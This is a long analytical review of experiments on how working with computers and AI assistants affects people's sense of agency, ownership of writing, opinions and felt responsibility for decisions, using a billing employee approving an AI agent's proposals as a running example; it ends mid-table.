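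Each student worked alone, with the other student or with a computer. When they worked with a partner, the cursor sat halfway between the two partners' positions, and the student felt a pull towards it. The computer picked a button at random and moved straight to it, slightly faster than a person would and without ever changing course, so it more or less pulled the student through the button press.

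| Who moved the cursor | Rated agency (−3 to +3) | Average estimate of the delay (true average 500 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 518 ms |

(The last column averages the published figures for the three delays.) Students reported almost no agency when the computer pulled them to the button, yet their time estimates were much the same as when they acted alone, and the differences in the last column were not significant overall. An experiment that measured only binding would have missed the difference in how much agency students reported.

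Practice rounds may have hidden a real difference. The students did thirteen rounds alone in training and a few more before every block but the first, and they learned the true delay afterwards. This could have corrected any binding in the condition where they acted alone, where binding might otherwise have been strongest. The pattern also varied with the delay, since students in both joint conditions gave estimates closer to the middle of the range.

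When two students worked together, though, binding did vary with their sense of intention. Those who felt that they had pressed the buttons intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own estimates when alone, than those who didn't (d = 0.82, a large difference). The movement records showed that the students who led also had stronger binding than those who followed. Woolford and Suzuki think that binding reflects how well someone can predict the movement, because a leader knows better than a follower when the button will go down. When students worked with the computer, the computer always led.

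Woolford and Suzuki describe an earlier experiment in which binding was weaker with a computer partner than with a human one, even when people believed the computer was human. The researchers took this as a sign that people sense something inhuman in how the machine moves. Either way, the explanation depends on how a shared movement feels, and the billing employee shares no movement with the agent.

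### A partner who might step in

A machine can also affect people's sense of control without acting. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), people had to stop a balloon on a screen before it burst, either alone or alongside a robot that could stop it too. When they stopped the balloon themselves, they felt less control over the outcome if the robot was there. The effect was about the same with a human partner, and it disappeared with a mechanical pump.

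This reverses the servomotor finding, in which the machine that looked least like a person was associated with the weakest sense of agency. Here, the machine weakened people's sense of agency only when it seemed like an agent. The tasks may explain the difference. In the reaction-time task, each partner had a separate share of the work, so a humanlike partner didn't take over any of the person's work, whereas the robot with the balloon could do the person's own job.

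*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used an on-screen partner instead of a physical robot. Online participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. They lost points on every round. Stopping the circle later lost them fewer points, but letting it turn red lost them the most. In some blocks, a partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling emoji, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a script that intervened on 30 per cent of rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its maximum size.

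A tone marked the key press, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed, then rated their control from 1 to 100. The first experiment had usable data from 123 participants. The second had usable data from 102 and added blocks in which Bobby only watched. The table gives the reproduced delay as a fraction of the real one, so a lower figure means stronger binding.

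| Condition | Control, first experiment | Delay, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Delay, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watched | not tested | not tested | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby could act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when the machine, Bobby, could step in, but the delay between their action and its outcome seemed shorter to them. This perceived shortening, called intentional binding, is often used as a measure of the sense of agency. If it is a valid measure, their sense of agency increased by that measure even though they felt less in control.

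The drop in the ratings is the firmer result. It appeared in both experiments, and in the second, people felt clearly less control when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched, so the drop depended on what Bobby could do. The analysis also left out rounds in which the participant hadn't acted, so people weren't just reporting that Bobby had done the job. That exclusion may have exaggerated the drop, though. Bobby acted only late, so the remaining rounds probably contained more early presses, which lost participants more points and may have made them feel less in control.

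The evidence for stronger binding is thin. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times more likely if Bobby made a difference than if he didn't. Combining the two experiments raised this to 3, the usual threshold for taking an effect seriously. Le and colleagues' figures also don't support their conclusion that Bobby had to be able to act for binding to increase. Binding didn't differ reliably by whether Bobby could act (0.84) or only watched (0.87), and the statistics slightly favour no difference.

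Le and colleagues suggest that binding grew because people could leave the job to Bobby when he was there, so pressing the key themselves was a choice. They also suggest that the brain tracks its own actions more closely when someone else might be responsible for them. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, a news report on the study, describes this as heightened "unconscious brain activity", but the experiments measured only key presses and ratings.

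People stopped the circle in about 82 per cent of rounds when alone and in 66 to 68 per cent with Bobby. The drop looks like a bystander effect in what people did as well as in what they felt, but Bobby sometimes stopped the circle first, so the figures don't show whether anyone deliberately held back.

It's also unclear how much of a character a program needs before people feel less control when working with it. Bobby had a face and a name, and one of the researchers told Dolan that Bobby would supposedly feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. Yet participants' general tendency to see machines as humanlike didn't predict how much control they felt. The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* describes three experiments in which the partner was supposedly a person, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer, and people reported less control with all of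 them. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the mechanical pump, unless people thought a preprogrammed computer could decide to act.

A similar case for the billing employee might be an agent that resolves any complaint left untouched for an hour. An employee who deals with one in the first ten minutes has done all the work, but might feel less in control of the result than if the agent hadn't been there. The effect in the experiments was modest, between 5 and 10 points out of 100. Participants also knew within a second whether their press had worked, so these experiments don't show how long the feeling lasts.

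### Telling a machine what to do

In the last group of experiments, the person gives an instruction and someone or something else carries it out. In an experiment by Pfister and colleagues (2014), a leader pressed a button, which caused a first outcome. A follower then pressed a second button as quickly as possible, which caused another. The leader's time estimates showed binding with the follower's action, but neither person's showed binding with the final outcome. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

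Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. In their first experiment, with 35 usable participants, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square moved that way. Binding was strongest for the beep and weakened at each further step. But the chain of events was long, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

In the second experiment, 47 participants with usable data played a game in which a ghost could move left or right. One side won ten points and the other lost ten. In the specific condition, people pressed an arrow key, the voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the voice picked a direction at random. People estimated either the time between their key press and the voice or the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. After each set of 18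 rounds, they rated the extent to which they had caused the ghost to move in the last round.

Their errors averaged −42 ms for the first interval and +31 ms for the second, and did not depend on which key they had pressed. The ratings did depend on the key. Whether they won or lost points, people mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't when the voice had chosen it. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, though they can still judge that they caused that outcome.

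The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the data. The second interval started with the voice and ended with the ghost, so the participant did nothing at either end. The experiment therefore compared moving with watching again, and the watched event was described as an outcome of the person's instruction. A spoken word also takes a moment to say, so its timing is harder to judge than that of one's own key press.

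Didion and colleagues adjusted the errors for interval length by fitting a line through them, then analysed the remainders. With the usual kind of fit, the remainders average about zero over all the data, so if they are negative for one interval, they have to be positive for the other. The results therefore show that the first interval seemed shorter relative to the second, by about 73 ms. They can't show that the first had binding and the second had none, because a remainder of zero doesn't mean an accurate estimate. However, Didion and colleagues say that the unadjusted errors in their first experiment followed a similar pattern.

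Lack of movement may not fully explain these results. The follower in Pfister and colleagues' experiment pressed the button that caused the final outcome, yet showed no binding between the press and that outcome. Perhaps reacting to a signal as fast as possible leaves little sense of having decided anything. That might explain the follower's result, but it does little to explain why a leader should feel no agency.

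In a better test, people would judge the whole interval from their key press to the ghost's movement, which lasted between half a second and 1.3 seconds. Other researchers have measured binding over longer intervals. The test would also need rounds in which people watched the program start the sequence by itself. If people didn't judge the interval to be shorter when they pressed the key themselves, there would be good reason to think that giving the instruction had no effect on their feeling of agency.

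The ratings may also show less than they seem to. "The computer" was a recorded script that either copied the participant's choice or picked a direction at random. In the general condition, people had no influence over the direction, and they correctly said that they hadn't caused the result. (They had caused it in the sense that the ghost would have stayed put if they hadn't pressed the space bar, but most of them evidently didn't take the question that way.) The experiment therefore compares having control with having none. It doesn't test a vague instruction to a competent machine, such as a key that means "win me points" and a computer that reliably does so. People who give an AI agent a goal and let it work out the steps are in that position, and the results don't predict how they would rate their part.

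Approval doesn't match either condition. The billing employee has read the name of the new tariff, while someone who presses the space bar doesn't know what will happen next. Pressing an arrow means choosing the direction, but the employee only allows the agent's choice. The experiment lacks a condition in which the computer announces "left" and the participant presses one key to allow it or another to stop it.

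### Attempts to restore the feeling

If automation weakens people's sense of agency partly because they can't see what the machine is doing, telling them might help. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments, described in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, to test whether telling operators a system's next step makes them feel more in control, accept the system more readily and perform better. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that messages of this kind increased the sense of control and acceptance among people supervising an automated system.

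In some conditions of the obstacle-avoidance experiment, the display showed the system's level of confidence in the direction to take. People who saw this had a stronger sense of agency and more confidence in the decision, avoided obstacles better, and viewed the system more favourably.

Both remedies seem to make people feel more in control, but it is less clear that they give people more control. A message that announces what is about to happen is a preview, and previews raised people's sense of agency in the "helping hands" study even though they had no influence over the hands. The confidence display is harder to dismiss because people performed better with it. But better performance raises the sense of agency by itself, so the display may have had no direct effect on it. An experiment could check this by showing an accurate confidence figure in one condition and a random one in another.

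*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* recommends telling people about a system's intentions at more than one level. The billing employee's screen might show the goal ("reduce this customer's bill") as well as the step ("move the account to the new tariff"). The employee could then check whether the new bill would be lower once the old discount had gone. A confidence figure gives them nothing to check, and an agent may report 95 per cent confidence without having opened the old contract.

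The paper warns of this danger. It says that explanations shouldn't simply persuade operators to accept whatever the algorithm proposes, and it acknowledges that illusions of control raise ethical questions. It also suggests that such illusions might help by keeping operators engaged enough to notice errors and take over in an emergency.

One study it cites casts doubt on that hope. A car's monitoring system reminded drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, and they did, but they still didn't engage with the driving and failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its path.

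Didion and colleagues instead propose adding friction to a system, so that people have to stop and think about their responsibility before they give an instruction. Neither of their experiments tested this. Friction would at least target the judgement of agency, which in their game depended on whether people had really decided something. A pause before "approve" would give the billing employee time to think, but the employee could still choose only between the agent's tariff and nothing.

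## Experiments on writing with AI suggestions

Unlike the experiments with balloons and aircraft, writing experiments produce a text that remains after the task is over. Researchers can therefore ask people whether the text is theirs and whether they would take responsibility for it, and can ask them a week later whose ideas it contains.

### From ownership to responsibility

In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task, either alone or with a GPT-based assistant. People with the assistant felt less in control and less invested in the text, knew it less well, and saw less of themselves in it. They also felt less ownership of it and less responsibility for it.

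Rose and colleagues report that ownership "fully mediates" the effect on responsibility, meaning that the assistant made people feel less responsible by making the text feel less like theirs. A mediation analysis of this kind usually fits two equations:

ownership = i₁ + a × AI + error

responsibility = i₂ + c′ × AI + b × ownership + error

AI is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the others, and i₁ and i₂ are constants. The total effect of the assistant on responsibility is c′ + ab, where ab is the indirect effect through ownership and c′ is everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant lowers ownership by 2 points, and that people who feel one point less ownership also feel half a point less responsible. The indirect effect is then −2 × 0.5 = −1 point. If responsibility fell by 1.1 points in total, c′ is −0.1. Researchers call mediation "full" when they can't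 distinguish c′ from zero, but with 138 people, c′ could easily be real and still too small to detect.

The bigger problem is that b, the link between feeling ownership and feeling responsible, is only a correlation. The researchers decided who got the assistant, so the experiment can show that the assistant lowered both feelings, but they didn't control how much ownership each person felt. Conscientious people may feel more of both, or people may come to see a text as theirs because they expect to answer for it.

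The two questionnaires may also measure much the same feeling. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) counts responsibility as one of four components of ownership, and people's answers on the four agreed very closely (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). If responsibility is nearly a component of ownership, full mediation is roughly what we would expect, whatever the causes are. A manager who reads the result causally might let the billing employees personalise the agent's letters in the hope that they will take more responsibility for the letters, but this analysis can't show whether they would.

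### How much people have to write

Joshi and Vogel varied how much of the writing people did. Each of 31 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one story themselves. For the other three, they wrote prompts of 3 words, 50 to 100 words, and 150 to 200 words, and GPT-3.5 wrote a story from each. Ownership and mental demand are on scales from 1 to 7, and similarity is on a scale from 0 to 1.

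| What the participant wrote | Ownership | Mental demand | Similarity of prompt and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 | 0.27 |
| 50–100-word prompt | 3.90 | 2.68 | 0.43 |
| 150–200-word prompt | 4.57 | 3.90 | 0.59 |
| The story itself | 6.29 | 4.10 | identical |

Writing the longest prompt was about as demanding as writing the story (last two rows), yet people felt much less ownership of the result. Hard work evidently isn't enough to make people feel ownership if a model then replaces their words. Across all the stories, ownership also correlated more strongly with similarity (0.75) than with time spent (0.45), although these correlations pool the four conditions and so partly repeat the differences shown in the table. Participants went through all four conditions and could probably guess what pattern the researchers expected, but it is hard to attribute a gap of 4.5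 points on a seven-point scale to a wish to please them.

In a second experiment, people had to write even longer prompts, but their sense of ownership stopped rising. Joshi and Vogel then made people hold down the submit button for longer if their prompt was short, and people wrote more. This kind of friction is more practical than a pause for reflection, because people can avoid the wait by contributing something.

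The form of the help also affects people's sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites one study in which paragraph-long suggestions reduced ownership more than single-sentence suggestions did, and another in which people felt less ownership when they edited the AI's writing than when the AI edited theirs. Joshi and Vogel add that people felt more ownership of phrases they had to accept by hand than of phrases the system inserted automatically. Accepting a phrase by hand therefore seems to increase ownership, though probably much less than writing it does.

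### Labels and signatures

Some of the lost ownership might come from simply knowing that a machine was involved. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which Nikolova and colleagues (2026) showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands the same three slogans encouraging people to drink water. The only difference was that half the participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI software had.

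The AI label made the task feel less meaningful, but only by a tiny 0.07 standard deviations. It also reduced the share of people who added a slogan of their own by 3.4 percentage points, a drop of roughly an eighth, since only 26 per cent of participants offered one. The researchers measured meaning and effort rather than ownership, and nobody in the study worked with an AI system. Still, the small effect suggests that the label alone would not explain most of the ownership people lose when a model writes for them.

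People who feel little ownership of a text may sign it anyway. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each post four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one card themselves, changed up to 30 words in a second written by GPT-3, picked a third from three options, and received a fourth ready-made. They then marked whom each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI". They placed all three AI-written cards significantly closer to "AI" than the one they wrote themselves. Yet no more than seven of the 30 named the AI in the author field of any card.

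People rated their control higher when they could edit a card, but no higher when they picked one of three cards than when they received a single one. This counts against the idea, from the experiments on orders, that a choice of several tariffs would preserve more of the billing employee's sense of agency, though the sample of 30 people is small. For approvals, changing even a few words may increase the sense of control more than choosing from a list.

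In a second study, 96 people received one card supposedly from an AI system and another supposedly from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a menu that included both, and 71 named the AI. The menu probably explains much of the increase, since an empty box labelled "author" encourages people to type their own name. But the increase may also be due to the second study using only ready-made cards, or to its timing in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, when many more people had heard of such systems.

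Draxler and colleagues also report that people credited the AI less often than Sasha, the human ghostwriter, whom 79 people named. Their test statistic can't be larger than 8 with the counts they report, but they give it as 31.9. The test must have used other counts or contains an error, so the difference in how often people credit AI and human ghostwriters is uncertain.

The weak link between whose text people feel it is and whom they name as its author holds up. In the second study, the correlation between people's sense that the text belonged to the AI and their naming it as an author was only 0.24. Several participants explained that AI was just a tool, like a word processor. The question about who *should* own the text may also have made them think about rights rather than feelings. The billing employee's name on a letter is therefore poor evidence that the employee feels the letter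 is theirs, though the customer will still hold them responsible for it.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

All these ratings come from people who had just seen who wrote what. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, waited about a week. Their 184 participants came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the sea, then wrote a sentence about each. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. With it, they could only paste in its text and delete from it, so they couldn't do the work themselves.

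A week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They would have answered each question correctly half the time by guessing.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
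|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own 62 per cent of the time. When the AI had written the sentence expressing a person's own idea, people credited the idea to the AI 36 per cent of the time. Their confidence was not a useful indicator of whether they were right in either case.

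The likely reason is that people worked out the answer from the text in front of them, and a sentence in their own style suggested that the idea was theirs too. The test showed the sentence but not the original idea, and 58 per cent of participants said they had gone by things like tone, grammar and length. Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates memory from guessing. They estimated that people remembered the source of about 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised and guessed for the rest, leaning slightly towards claiming the idea as their own.

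People usually see their old work as they did in this test, as finished text with no record of where each part came from. So even if the test created the confusion by leaving out the idea, the same confusion could arise at work. For example, if the agent suggests the new tariff and the billing employee types the reasons into the case notes, the notes will read like the employee's own thinking when the customer calls a month later. The employee may well accept the blame for the agent's idea. If the agent had written up the employee's decision, the employee might blame the agent instead.

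### Taking on an opinion

AI suggestions can also change people's opinions on the subject they're writing about. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

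That left open whether the arguments themselves had persuaded people or whether the way people encountered them mattered. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, tested this. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw inline completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured such tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

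People who wrote with the completions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's view, on a five-point scale, than those who had no help. This is equivalent to almost half of them moving one step, say from "neutral" to "somewhat in favour". The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift. But this doesn't prove that writing with an AI has an effect of its own. People read the list once, before writing, while the completions kept appearing as people wrote, so repetition and timing could explain the difference.

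The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so they may have differed from the unaided group from the start. But opponents of testing would probably reject the suggestions most often, which should have made the shift harder to find.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Opinions again shifted towards the view the AI's suggestions favoured, whether liberal or conservative, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided didn't change. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning participants about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling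 them afterwards.

The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown how long the new opinions last. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position. A half-point shift would matter a good deal for a close vote, but only if it lasted.

### Reading instead of thinking

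Williams-Ceci gives several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, or infer their opinion from it, much as Wegner and Wheatley think people infer their own will from a thought and an act. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. The first two explanations seem to require that people wrote something slanted, so it is unclear how they would apply to people who accepted no suggestions.

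For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, while playing back a recording of each person's session. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, which is when writers stop to think. One participant was framing a sentence when the suggestion arrived, and another complained of reading when they should have been thinking. People asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought, and often accepted it because they didn't disagree. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one criticism after another because the criticisms "weren't wrong".

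The researchers then analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session, which means much of the time saved on typing went into reading.

The suggestions also affected the text people wrote themselves. If someone had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If the chance would otherwise be 10 per cent in each case, it would rise to about 31 per cent for the whole essay and about 15 per cent for the text they typed themselves.

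These odds probably overstate the AI's influence. The model continued the person's own text, so someone already writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with a positive one wrote more about global connections. So even a writer who accepted no suggestions could produce a slanted essay by answering or illustrating the points in them.

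Hardly any of this felt to participants like a loss of control. "I have my free will, I hope," one said, adding that they could always change the text later. Another said the AI hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023), a study of the short ready-made replies in messaging software, defines agency as the power to decide and to act, and argues that priming and time pressure can reduce it even when users are free to ignore every reply. The writers could accept or reject each suggestion, but they didn't choose which suggestions they saw. An approver has the same kind of control and might find it just as reassuring.

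Bhat and colleagues made their assistant opinionated so that its influence would be easier to see. An ordinary email program might interrupt people just as much without pushing them toward any one opinion.

### Disowning the words, keeping the view

People in these experiments disowned text they had accepted, and they also adopted opinions and ideas that a machine had supplied. These results are compatible because someone can truthfully say "the AI wrote that paragraph" and still be persuaded by it. Measuring ownership would therefore not detect the change of opinion.

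People are most likely to disown a text when it arrives whole, they have added little to it, and someone asks them about it immediately. The ready-made postcard and the story from a three-word prompt are the clearest examples. In both cases people can easily see a cause of the text other than their own thoughts, which weakens the sense of authorship according to the theory of apparent mental causation. People are more likely to adopt a suggested idea when it arrives in small pieces while they are still thinking, when they don't object to it, and when they can refuse it. Putting the idea into their own words makes them more likely to remember it later as theirs.

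Using their own words therefore makes people feel that a text is more their own, which an employer who wants responsible staff would welcome, but it also hides where the idea came from. If the billing employee had to type a reason for every approval, they would probably feel more responsible for the decision. But they would be writing that reason with the agent's proposal in front of them, and might convince themselves that the new tariff is right without opening the old contract.

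The order of the steps may matter. In Joshi and Vogel's experiments, people wrote their prompts before the model produced anything, so the added detail was their own. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly elaborated on what the model had already suggested. An employee who noted what they would do for the customer before seeing the agent's proposal would be closer to the people in Joshi and Vogel's experiments, and would also have a record of which idea was theirs.

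## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

Many decisions take effect at once, often on someone else, whereas a writer can still change a sentence after accepting it from an AI. Researchers have studied such decisions with simulated drone strikes, factory inspections, loan applications and games for money. Usually a machine recommends something and a person decides. Few of these experiments measure how responsible the person feels, and those that do use quite different measures.

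### Advice on whether to attack

Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without help in one block, with an aggressive AI adviser in another and with a cautious one in a third. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted with the advice. They also felt less responsible with either adviser than without one, although they always made the final decision.

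The cautious adviser also lowered the cadets' ratings of how responsible they felt. It should have made little difference if they had only wanted to share the blame for civilian deaths, so the presence of advice may be enough to lower the ratings. However, holding fire can also be a mistake, and the cadets may have wanted to share the blame for that. Binding was stronger in the morally difficult cases than in the others. This need not conflict with the ratings, because the binding result compares kinds of case, while the drop in felt responsibility compares working with and without an adviser.

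Even people who take the stakes seriously will follow bad advice. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes another drone simulation, in which participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. They made a choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could then change it. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final ones about 50 per cent. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their choice and felt more confident in it.

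AI advice seems to sway people on moral questions much as human advice does. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule made them more likely to do so, while advice to save the greater number had little effect. Whether the advice came from an AI system or a person made no significant difference. In a second study, with twenty dilemmas that included everyday ones, AI advice was again as influential as human advice, whether the advice was selfish or altruistic.

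### The share of a decision that is the person's

To say whether the cadets felt *too little* responsibility, researchers would need to know how much they actually contributed. The entropy measure from Douer and Meyer is an attempt to calculate this. In its general form, the person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's advice and Z is the action that follows. If the system always does what the person chooses, Z is the same as the person's choice X, which gives the simpler formula for the billing employee.

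In the earlier example, where the agent recommended a change for half of all complaints and the employee followed 95 per cent of its advice, the share was about 0.29. It may seem odd that disagreeing 5 per cent of the time earns someone 29 per cent of the responsibility. The reason is that entropy gives a lot of weight to rare, surprising events. H(Z) is 1 bit here, and

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

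so the few disagreements supply three quarters of the remaining uncertainty. (The 2019 paper prints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). It should be H(X,Y) − H(Y), as in the 2018 paper, although the two are equal in this example.)

The share also depends on the even split. If the agent recommended a change for 90 per cent of complaints and the employee still followed 95 per cent of its advice, H(Z) would fall to about 0.58 bits and the share would rise to about 0.49, even though the employee would be no more independent. Real approval queues are probably uneven in this way, so comparing scores between departments could be misleading.

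A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't account for whether the person was right. An employee who overrules the agent in exactly the 5 per cent of cases where it missed a discount scores 0.29, the same as a colleague who overrules it just as often at random. Someone who ignores the agent and tosses a coin scores 1, while someone who always does the opposite of what it recommends scores 0, because the advice completely determines what they do.

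Douer and Meyer avoid most of this problem by basing their calculations on an ideal operator, who knows how good the system is and departs from its advice only when their own evidence outweighs it, so that disagreement is a sign of useful information. Their model predicts that the human share falls as the system gets better relative to the person. In their main numerical example, the share drops below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, meaning that it separates the two kinds of case by more than twice as many standard deviations. The score is the same whether the system waits for permission or goes ahead unless someone stops it, provided that people make the same choices.

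### What people contributed and what they reported

To test the model on people, Douer and Meyer had 60 students in Tel Aviv play quality inspectors at a factory. Each saw a rectangle and had to judge from its height whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A small square turned red or green to show how an automatic system had classified the item, and the student clicked "accept" or "reject". Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact one, and learned at once whether they had been right.

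Half the students judged rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and an ideal judge would get about 69 per cent of them right unaided. The other half judged easier ones, of which an ideal judge would get about 87 per cent right. Every student judged 100 items with a system that was right 69 per cent of the time and another 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, another 30 students worked with the hard rectangles and two systems of the higher sensitivity. One system was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so cautiously that it caught nearly every defect, but only about half of its warnings were correct.

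In the table, the ideal share is what the model predicts for a perfect operator, and the measured share comes from the students' choices. The self-rating runs from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean a larger contribution.

| Students and system | Ideal share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard items, stronger system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
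| Easy items, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy items, stronger system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment, cautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the measured shares well. Its predictions were least accurate for students who had hard items and a good system. These students should have done little more than copy the coloured square, but they contributed nearly half of the decision. They took on too much causal responsibility, which made the results worse for the imaginary factory. With the system's help, their sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the system alone, which corresponds to roughly 84 per cent correct instead of 87 if both kinds of error are equally common.

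The students' self-ratings correlated strongly with their measured contributions (0.94). That correlation compares six group averages, so it shows that people generally notice when they are contributing less, but not that any particular person does. The students' opinion of the system explained more of their self-ratings than their measured contribution did. An employee who thinks highly of the billing agent might therefore report playing a small part in the decisions even after correcting many of them.

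It's also doubtful that the self-ratings measure felt responsibility. They average responses to three statements, one about using the system, one about relying on it more than on one's own ability, and one about being able to do as well without it. Someone can agree that they relied heavily on a machine and still feel responsible for the result. Only one statement in the questionnaire mentioned responsibility, and it concerned people in general: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process".

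Students agreed with that statement more strongly than their self-ratings would suggest. With hard items and the stronger system, they rated their own contribution at 2.5 but the human's responsibility at 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers before comparing them, and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing patterns across systems, but it removes the difference in level between the two sets. The original numbers are equally consistent with people thinking that a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

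### Judging oneself and being judged

A better way to compare felt and assigned responsibility is to have the person making the decisions and an observer judge the same decisions. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had one participant in each pair do a decision task with an automated system while the other watched. Overall, both gave similar judgements of how much responsibility the person doing the task had. But those who did the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system rather than to their own limits, while the observers took too little account of how good the system was.

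In a billing department, an employee who rightly trusts a good AI agent will sometimes approve a mistake. The employee may then sincerely feel that the agent made the error, while the manager, who sees only that a person made the final decision, just as sincerely thinks the employee should have caught it.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies in which 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, about equally whether it was a machine or a human. In the third study, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. So if an audit log clearly shows that an AI agent skipped an old contract, a manager may blame the agent. When nobody can tell who made the mistake, people have to rely on their own assumptions.

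### An AI partner instead of a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people fill that gap in favour of the machine. Nobody in the study worked with an AI system, and it made a different comparison from the experiment with the cadets. Its findings therefore don't contradict that experiment, although the title suggests that working with an AI system makes people feel more responsible.

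Participants read a story about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story didn't reveal which member had caused the error. In some versions participants imagined being a person on the team, and in others they judged a fictional employee. They divided the responsibility between that person and the other member on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the person was fully responsible.

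| Study and sample | Whom participants rated | Partner was AI | Partner was human |
|---|---|---|---|
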